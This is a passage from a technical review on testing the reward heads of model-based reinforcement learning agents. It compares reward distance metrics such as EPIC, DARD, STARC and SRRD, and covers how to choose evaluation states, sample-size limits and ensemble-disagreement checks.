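| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards provide the clearest evidence. For one of them, Wulfe and colleagues shuffled the actions and next states in the training data, so the network learned from the kind of impossible transitions EPIC uses. Policies trained on the two rewards were equally good, but in Bouncing Balls the EPIC distance was 0.690 with ordinary data and 0.014 with shuffled data. The high distance therefore came from errors on impossible transitions, which did not affect the policy.

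Bouncing Balls may exaggerate the problem, because Wulfe and colleagues chose network inputs that would make impossible transitions troublesome, such as a squared distance between the two states. The effect was smaller in Reacher, which had no such inputs, but EPIC still ranked the preference reward above the ordinary regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 barely reflect how much the returns differed.

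Training on shuffled data is rarely practical, because it requires true rewards for impossible transitions. A program that defines the reward can calculate these rewards, but the environment never produces them. EPIC has the same requirement whenever the true reward depends on both states.

### What local comparisons miss

If the reward depends only on the next state, for example, DARD's transformation reduces to R(s′) minus the average reward of the states that could have followed s, while EPIC's reduces to R(s′) minus a constant. DARD therefore compares each outcome with the nearby alternatives, and EPIC compares it with everything in the data.

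DARD's local comparisons work badly when nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because subtracting one from another leaves mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze, where a reward fitted by regression had a DARD distance of 0.195 on random data and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When they made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. EPIC's impossible transitions did little harm in PointMaze because the true reward does not depend on the next state, and the learned rewards tended not to either.

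DARD can also miss an error that covers a whole region. Suppose true rewards vary from cell to cell in a building with two rooms, and a learned reward adds the same bonus to every cell in one of them. Away from the doorway, the bonus applies to every state the agent could reach next, so it cancels. The DARD distance can then be small even if the bonus would lead a policy into the wrong room. The EPIC distance includes the bonus in every cell, as long as the data cover both rooms.

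DARD is also more sensitive to the coverage distribution because it stays close to the recorded transitions. In Reacher, its distance for the ordinary regression reward was 0.050 on random data and 0.184 on expert data, while EPIC's barely changed, from 0.182 to 0.175. DARD ranked the learned rewards in the same order on both datasets, so a tester can compare DARD distances within one dataset but not across datasets.

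The transition model can also cause errors. Wulfe and colleagues describe a learned driving model that never predicts collisions because they are rare. Two rewards that differ only in how they score collisions could then have a DARD distance of zero, unless the test data contain collisions. In their experiments, learned transition models usually gave almost the same distances as accurate ones. The exception was Reacher with expert data, where the distance for the ordinary regression reward fell from 0.184 with the accurate model to 0.143 with the learned one. The learned model moved the arm too far from the goal, into positions where the reward was easier to predict.

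### A reward head that is wrong only where the policy never goes

Suppose the reward depends only on which of ten rooms the agent enters. One room has a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0. A reward head predicts all of them correctly except for one room, where it predicts 1 instead of 0. The policy never enters that room, so the on-policy error is zero.

The EPIC distance depends on how often the wrong room appears in the test data. If the agent enters all ten rooms equally often, the distance is 0.41. If the wrong room makes up 1% of the data and the others share the rest equally, it is 0.15. If the wrong room is missing from the data, it is 0. DARD can detect the error without a recorded visit to the wrong room if that room opens off a room in the data, because the transition model then samples it as a possible next state. If the wrong room is further away, the DARD distance is 0.

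Neither distance shows whether an error would cost the agent anything, as the underestimate of room B did in the three-room example.

If the head is wrong only on transitions that no policy can make, EPIC can give a large distance and DARD a distance near zero. DARD's distance is the useful one under the present dynamics. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes another distance for fixed dynamics that is zero between rewards that differ only on such transitions, because the difference cannot affect any policy's performance. EPIC's distance is useful if the dynamics might change. Wulfe and colleagues accept that it can be reasonable to treat two such rewards as different, but they recommend DARD for physical environments whose dynamics are unlikely to change much.

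Impossible transitions can also reveal what rule a network has learned. Michaud and colleagues' gridworld network predicted a reward whenever no goal was visible. EPIC would pair images from different episodes, and in some pairs the second image would show the agent standing where the goal was in the first image, with a goal in the other corner. The true reward for such a pair is 1, but the network would probably output about 0. DARD with accurate dynamics would never sample this pair.

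The dispute matters less for many reward heads inside agents. MuZero's head takes a state and an action but no next state, so the averages in EPIC's canonical form require unusual combinations of state and action but not impossible transitions. For a head that takes only the state after the action, EPIC only shifts the predictions by a constant. If the true reward also depends only on that state, a tester could calculate the Pearson distance directly.

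By design, EPIC and DARD also do not detect one kind of semantic drift. If a head's output gradually becomes a shaped version of the environment's reward, both distances stay at zero while the ordinary reward error grows. Shaping does not change the best policy, but it could lead a MuZero-style search to make worse choices. This drift is unlikely while the head still trains on observed rewards, because the loss penalises any shaping on the training data. It is more likely in rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations.

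### Later reward distances

Skalse and colleagues criticise both methods. EPIC can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically under any dynamics. DARD has no proven regret bound, and impossible transitions can still affect it. In their example, three states form a loop, and every action moves the agent to the next state. Two rewards are 0 on all possible transitions and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy has a return of 0 under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

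Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC. One version uses the value V(s) of each state under a fixed policy, such as a random one, to transform the reward:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)].

S′ comes from the real dynamics, so impossible transitions have no effect. The result measures how much better an action is than the fixed policy's usual choice. After rescaling, two rewards are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. A STARC distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so a large distance means that some policy that scores higher under the learned reward is much worse under the true reward.

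Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. DARD barely beat EPIC, but because the rewards were randomly generated, the test does not measure the problem of a trained network giving arbitrary outputs on unfamiliar transitions.

STARC is harder to use in large environments because the tester must estimate a value function for each reward. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, so they ranked the three rewards correctly despite being inaccurate.

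*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares distributions of trajectories instead of individual transitions. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures whether a reward ranks these distributions in the same order as a person does. In endless episodes, shaping does not affect the order if the distributions have the same starting states. The tester needs no impossible transitions, but cannot tell from a correct order which steps have the wrong reward.

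Missing data are a more basic problem. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) examine what happens when the tester knows rewards only for recorded transitions. They took a constant reward in an environment with eight states, added random shaping 1,000 times, and computed EPIC's canonical reward for one transition each time. With every transition recorded, the result was always about 0, as it should be. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and to 7.36 with about 77% missing. Their version of EPIC divides the sum of the recorded rewards by the expected number of transitions, so missing ones distort the averages and the shaping no longer cancels.

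Nyanhongo and colleagues' own distance, SRRD, averages over the transitions in the data and adds four terms to cancel the shaping that would otherwise remain. In a 20 × 20 grid where the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions. EPIC was hardly better there than a raw correlation at recognising equivalent rewards, while SRRD was much better. In a separate test, the researchers identified which agent a reward came from by finding the most similar known rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 cases and than DARD in 24.

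These tests favour methods that remove shaping, since the shaping in the grid was up to five times as large as the rewards. They also do not measure regret. But anyone testing a reward head faces the same shortage of data. The head outputs a number for any input, while a tester without the code that defines the reward has true rewards only for transitions that have happened.

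## How to choose the states for an evaluation

A tester has true rewards only for transitions that someone has recorded or can still produce, and must decide which ones to collect. The choice depends on what the reward head is for. In the three-room example, after new data had corrected room C, the head predicted the reward exactly for the room the agent entered but was off by 0.8 for the best room. This error matters if someone will use the head to choose a different room.

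### Decide what the test is for

| Question | States to test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Is the head accurate where the agent acts now? | Fresh episodes from the current policy, with its usual search and randomness | Reward error and signed error |
| Can a planner rely on it beyond the current policy? | Action sequences that the planner rates highly, run in the real environment; episodes from a better agent or a person | Overestimates on the planner's choices, underestimates on the better agent's path |
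| Will it serve a later policy? | Exploration data, other agents' episodes, a retraining test | Overestimates that a new policy could reach, missed rewards |
| Does its output still represent reward? | Constructed states, and one fixed set of states for all checkpoints | Outputs that follow a wrong rule or change during training |

The error on states from the replay buffer is a useful baseline, although the tester can't use it to answer any of these questions. If the error is high even there, the tester should look for a fault in the training or the measurement before collecting anything else.

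Planning is the hardest case, because the regret bound depends on the best policy's path, which nobody knows in advance. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, address the same problem for dynamics errors. Their bound adds the model's error along the best policy's path to its error along the path of the policy chosen in the model. They then replace each of these errors with the error along the path of the policy that maximizes the model's average error. Neither original error can be larger than this, so the bound still holds.

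The same step works for reward errors. If E is the largest average reward error that any policy can meet, then

regret ≤ 2E / (1 − γ).

In the three rooms, once C is corrected, a policy that always enters B gives E = 0.8. The bound is 1.6 and the actual regret is 0.4, so the bound is loose, but the tester can use it to decide what to search for. In a simulator, the tester could train a policy to maximise |r̂ − r|, since the simulator supplies the true reward at every step. Unlike a retraining test, this search would find underestimates as well as overestimates. It would still miss errors that the searching policy never reaches, and random rewards would draw the policy away from real errors.

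### Keep the sets apart

A pooled average error depends on how many states each set contributes. Suppose the reward error is 0.01 on 100,000 buffer states and 0.30 on 5,000 exploration states. The pooled error is 0.024. If the buffer grows to a million states with the same error, the pooled error falls to 0.011, although the head has not improved on either set. Reporting the two errors separately avoids this problem.

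Held-out data should consist of whole episodes, because neighbouring steps are often almost identical. If a tester holds out a random 10% of steps instead, 99% of the held-out steps have at least one direct neighbour in the training data. For an agent that learns online, the tester has to set episodes aside as they arrive, for example by keeping every twentieth episode out of the buffer. The agent then has 5% less data to train on.

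Signed error matters because the direction of the errors varies between agents. Berger and colleagues found that Dreamer-type agents overestimated rewards in imagined rollouts. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports that a driving agent's model instead predicted extreme negative rewards, such as those for collisions, more often than they occurred. The reward error also grew with the length of the rollout. The rollouts started from 512 replayed trajectories and repeated the recorded actions, so a change of policy could not explain the errors.

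The tester should also split the signed error by true reward and again by predicted reward, because the two splits can differ considerably. In the earlier example of a reward of 1 on one of five indistinguishable steps, suppose the head predicts 0.2 on each. Grouped by true reward, the head is 0.8 too low on the rewarded step and 0.2 too high on the others. Grouped by predicted reward, it has no bias, because the true reward on steps with a prediction of 0.2 averages 0.2. The split by true reward shows whether the head misses high-reward states. The split by predicted reward is closer to the error that affects a planner, since a planner picks states by their predictions. Where rewards are rare, totals over a short window or an anticipation probe are better than either split.

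Imagined states need a separate evaluation set, with the error reported at each rollout depth. If the head also predicts the same rewards from observation-informed latent states, its own errors can be distinguished from errors in the imagined states.

The test should also stop when the episode ends. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, scored imagined rollouts of a short gridworld task with lava, and 99.7% ended within the 15 imagined steps. The scoring rule kept counting predictions after the end, on latent states the model had never trained on, so 10–38% of the rollouts it selected as good examples had walked into the lava. Nijjer fixed this by weighting each predicted reward by the probability that the episode was still running.

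### What the pattern of errors suggests

Once the sets are separate, the tester can compare the learned head's error on states the policy visits with its error on states the policy does not visit. Some sets are easier than others, so the tester also needs a baseline for each set. A sensible one is the error of a head that always outputs the set's median reward. If almost every reward in the exploration data is zero, this constant head does very well, and a low error from the learned head on that data means little.

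| Visited states | Unvisited states | What this suggests | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The head is accurate wherever it was tested | It learned the reward; it learned another rule that agrees on all these states; the average hides rare rewards |
| Low | High | The head fits familiar data but does not generalise | Too little data; a wrong rule; an encoder that misreads unfamiliar observations |
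| High | Low | Something affects familiar states in particular | Rewards there are larger or harder to time; the policy has just changed; a policy or planning loss has altered the head |
| High | High | The output is not the environment's immediate reward | Too little training; a shaped or rescaled reward; wrong units or a one-step misalignment |

If the error is high only on unvisited states, the tester can help narrow down the cause by training a copy of the head on half of the unvisited episodes and testing it on the rest. A sharp drop in error suggests that the original head lacked data, although it may also have learned a wrong rule that the new data corrected. If the error stays high, the latent state may not contain the information the head needs.

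High error on unvisited states may also be harmless. An agent can still act well in unfamiliar states, by luck or because the environment limits the damage, so Chen and colleagues call their world-model loss a pessimistic indicator of performance.

If error is high only on visited states, one possible cause is a loss that trains the head for something other than reward prediction. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes et al., 2022) describes agents that train their model and value function together on a predicted return, which adds predicted rewards to a predicted value. Suppose the true reward is 1, the next state's true value is 5 and γ is 0.9, so the return is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A network that outputs a reward of 0.1 and a next value of 6 also gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. A loss that compares only the total is the same in both cases, so the head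 can be wrong by 0.9 on a state that it trains on constantly.

This would be semantic drift, but it would not reduce performance, at least while the agent uses the same value function. If the value is 1 too high wherever the reward is shifted in this way, the new rewards are a shaped version of the old ones, and a policy trained on them from scratch could also do well. A gradient from the policy loss can do more harm, because it may raise the predicted reward for whatever the policy already does. Both kinds of loss act mostly on states that the agent visits or imagines from its own experience, so the damage could be greatest there, though changes to a shared network can also affect other states.

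MuZero and DreamerV3 train their reward heads directly on observed rewards, which counteracts drift in the head. Drift is a greater risk if the direct reward loss has a small or zero weight. To check for it, the tester can freeze the rest of the network and train a new head on recorded rewards alone. If the new head is accurate on held-out episodes where the old one is not, the latent state still contains the reward and the old head has drifted.

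The representation may also have changed while the head stayed the same. Nijjer measured this effect on the frozen actor of a DreamerV3 agent whose world model continued training. In three runs, the actor's return on the task it had learned ended at 0, 0 and 0.07, out of a possible 1. Comparing checkpoints on a fixed set of states shows when the error appeared, and running the old encoder with the old head shows whether the head itself changed.

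### How many states are enough

A tester who wants the error under a new policy may not have to run it. If the buffer contains the right states, the tester can give each one a weight w, equal to its density ratio, and take a weighted average of the errors. The cost is that a few states may end up with most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes the effective sample size as the number of full-information examples that the data provide. It is close to the full sample size when the weights are nearly equal and much smaller when a few weights dominate (*Stable Asynchrony*, 2026).

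Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 states and the new policy stays in a region that contains only 10 of them. Each of those 10 states gets a weight of 100, and the rest get 0. The effective sample size is 1,000² / (10 × 100²) = 10. If the errors in that region have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average is about 0.095, ten times what 1,000 independent states from the region would give. If the 10 states come from one episode, the true uncertainty is even greater.

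Weights for whole sequences of actions vary more than weights for single actions, because the ratios multiply from step to step. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reweighted the records of 44,894 stroke patients to evaluate a learned treatment policy. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴, and the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total. The paper cites 10% as a common minimum for that share. Capping the largest weights reduces the variance of the estimate but biases it.

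A large effective sample size can also be misleading, because the formula only includes states that are in the data. Suppose the new policy spends 20% of its time in a room that isn't in the buffer and otherwise behaves just like the old policies. All 1,000 buffer states have equal weight, so the effective sample size is 1,000, yet a fifth of the new policy's behaviour is untested. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more trajectories from the old policies cannot solve this, because they never visit the missing states. The tester has to run the new policy or find another policy that visits them.

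Large errors need a separate calculation. Suppose the head fails on a state when its error exceeds 0.5, and 300 independently sampled states include no failures. If the true share of failing states is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper limit on the failing share is about 1%. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that did not occur in a trial. They call it the rule of three because the limit for n samples is roughly 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that seeing no events does not prove there is no effect.

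A limit of 1% on the share of failing states applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. In the three-room example, room C made up 1% of the buffer, and the policy trained on the faulty head entered it every time. If a policy can visit some states 100 times as often as they appear in the test data, a failing share of 1% in the test could become 100% under that policy. To guarantee a share of at most 1% for such a policy, an evaluation would need about 30,000 samples without a failure.

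The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but each subgroup has fewer samples. If the 300 states are spread evenly over ten rooms, the limit for each room is about 10%. The samples must also be independent, and 300 steps from a single episode are not. A tester can instead run 300 episodes and count an episode as a failure if any state in it fails. If no episode fails, the upper limit on the share of failing episodes is about 1%.

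### Finding states where the head may be wrong

Random sampling is inefficient if failures are rare, so it makes sense to search for them as well. The simplest search uses random actions, but these often fail to reach the states that matter. Rigter and colleagues trained world models on data from random exploration and from Plan2Explore, a method that seeks states where the models in an ensemble disagree. They then fitted a reward predictor to the same data and trained policies inside each world model. When they chose the training environments at random, the hopping robot's average return in the worst tenth of test environments was 10 with random exploration and 279 with Plan2Explore. For a walking robot that had to flip over, the returns were closer, at 850 and 936. Random actions evidently make a robot tumble often but almost never hop, so a test set collected with them would contain few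 states in which the predicted reward for hopping could be wrong.

Near-misses are another good source. A robot that drops a cup just beside its target produces images that resemble a success but earn no reward. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) found such attempts indispensable for training a robot's world model, whose reward head shares a network with its video generator. The result concerns training data, but near-misses should be just as useful for testing. The wrong-drawer failures that Robometer scored incorrectly were also near-misses.

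#### Ensemble disagreement

The members of an ensemble tend to disagree where they lack data, so a tester can use the variance of their outputs to find unfamiliar states without knowing any true rewards.

An evaluation can include states on which several prediction heads disagree. *M³* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attaches four extra prediction heads to one network, trains each on a different part of every batch, and blocks their gradients from the rest of the network. It reports that this adds negligible computation. But these heads predict the next observation, so they may disagree about a state because its background is unusual, even when its reward is obvious.

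Disagreement about reward is more relevant to a reward test. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, Pasero et al., 2025) uses it to guide exploration. Several models predict the next latent states, a single reward head scores them, and the agent gets a bonus where the scores vary. The improvements were modest and come from two random seeds. If the models predict similar latent states and the head scores them wrongly, the scores will also be similar, so a test based on this method would miss the error. The tester needs several reward heads, preferably with separate encoders, to find it.

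#### Model-value inconsistency

In 2022, Filos and colleagues proposed a signal that needs no ensemble. An agent with a model and a value function can estimate the value of a state in many ways. It can use the value function directly, or add up k predicted rewards and then use the value function:

v̂ₖ = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ + γᵏ v̂(sₖ).

With a perfect model and value function, every k gives the same value estimate. The standard deviation of the estimates across values of k, called model-value inconsistency, is therefore a sign of error.

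They tested it on five video games with computer-generated levels. The inconsistency was low on training levels and higher on new ones, where it fell as the number of training levels increased. In a walking task where the agent got no reward below a threshold of 0.5, Dreamer scored an average of 80 out of 1,000 over three runs, compared with 330 for a version that sought out inconsistency and 280 for one that used an explicit ensemble of value functions.

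Low inconsistency does not mean that the rewards are right, although high inconsistency does mean that something is wrong. In the earlier example, the altered reward of 0.1 and the altered value of 6 still give 5.5, so the estimates agree. Dreamer's critic also learns from imagined rollouts scored by the reward head, so it can learn the head's mistakes. If the head predicts 0.9 for room C and the critic learns a value of 0.9 from it, there is no inconsistency. Inconsistency is more informative when the value function learns from real returns.

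#### Errors that disagreement misses

In 2026, Berger and colleagues tested whether ensemble disagreement reveals the errors that build up in Dreamer's imagined rollouts. They trained five one-step predictors for each agent and used them to pick the ten most familiar and ten least familiar starting states. They then ran the model for 50 steps and compared the predicted body positions with those in the simulator.

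In rollouts from familiar states, position error grew while ensemble disagreement stayed low. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon dropped to the same low level, while errors kept growing. This fits the paper's suggestion that rollouts drift back towards familiar latent states, where the ensemble's predictions of the next step agree.

Liu, Peng and colleagues had more success with ensemble disagreement in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (2026). They flag an imagined state if its disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that rollout depth, and discard a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. In a driving simulator, this filter and an exploration bonus based on disagreement together raised DreamerV3's average return from 375 to 476. Each also helped on its own. Using more than five ensemble members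 brought little further improvement.

The two results are compatible because a filter can improve training by removing the strangest rollouts, even if it misses many wrong but familiar-looking ones. Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose starting states and unusual actions for testing, but a poor way to certify a long rollout. The tester still needs to run the actions in the environment and compare the rewards.

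Testing some randomly chosen states where the ensemble agrees is also worthwhile, because it can reveal mistakes that the head and the ensemble share. Results from a search should stay separate from those of a random sample, because states chosen for high disagreement do not represent any policy's behaviour, and the rule of three does not apply to them.

### How much coverage is worth the cost

Broad coverage is most valuable when the policy may change, because a later policy may settle in states that the current one rarely visits. A reward head that will train new policies therefore needs to be tested on more than fresh on-policy episodes. Those episodes may be enough for an agent that has finished training and will stay in the same environment, especially if it no longer uses its reward head.

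Coverage can also be too broad. Most of the cartpole grid that Lambert and colleagues used was irrelevant to balancing the pole. Chen and colleagues got poor scores from pure exploration data on difficult tasks, partly because many of the trajectories were unrelated to the task. Weighting the task reward and an exploration bonus equally kept the agent closer to useful states, and on one of those tasks, making a four-legged robot run, this could do better than the task reward alone. A tester could collect exploration data the same way, although the best balance differed between tasks.

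On a physical robot, exploration can also damage the equipment, so human demonstrations and a simulator may have to supply most of the unfamiliar states. Running fresh episodes adds overhead too. Chen and colleagues ran four evaluation episodes every 5,000 steps to decide when their agents needed new data, and they note that checking less often would reduce the overhead. Their threshold for the ratio of loss on fresh data to loss on buffer data was 1.35. Raising it to 2.0 made training less stable, and lowering it to 1.2 added more data for little benefit. A tester could calculate the same ratio for reward error alone, but would have to choose a new threshold.

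Exploration episodes that reveal an error are useful training data, but once they enter the buffer they can no longer serve as a test. The tester then needs new episodes to find out whether the correction generalises.

### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have measured one reward head's error on all six sets of states: its replay buffer, fresh on-policy episodes, held-out episodes, exploration data, other policies' data and imagined states. Each existing study covers only some of these sets.

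In *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained world models on five datasets, from random to expert behaviour, in each of three simulated robot environments. They tested each model on all five datasets from its environment, which gives 75 combinations of training and test data. This range of data comes close to what a test of the reward head needs, but they report one error for the whole prediction, which includes many state variables and only one reward value. Chen and colleagues also use a combined loss, and leave a comparison of predicted and collected rewards to future work.

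Nijjer ran the closest test of the reward head itself. A DreamerV3 agent learned four gridworld tasks in sequence and kept all its data, but its performance on the second task collapsed. Nijjer expected the reward head to have forgotten that task too. He subtracted the head's average prediction on unrewarded steps from its average on successful ones. The difference was 0.90 on stored episodes and 0.87 on episodes from the degraded policy, and the head predicted no false rewards when that policy failed. In all three runs, the difference on stored episodes had barely changed since the end of training on the second task.

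The head could therefore still predict reward correctly after the actor had lost the skill. Further policy training inside the frozen model did not reliably restore the skill in any of the three runs, whereas imitating the best imagined rollouts restored it in all three. A tester who tried only further policy training could have wrongly concluded that the head was at fault.

Nijjer's measure gives a reward head that is too high by the same amount everywhere the same score as a perfect one, and the study includes no exploration data. The tasks are small, and the buffer never deleted anything, so the result may not hold for an agent with a limited buffer. A full comparison would save one checkpoint, collect each set of episodes separately, and report the head's signed error on every set in the environment's own units. Repeating it with several training seeds and two buffer sizes would show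 whether the gaps between the sets are consistent and whether they depend on what the agent has deleted.
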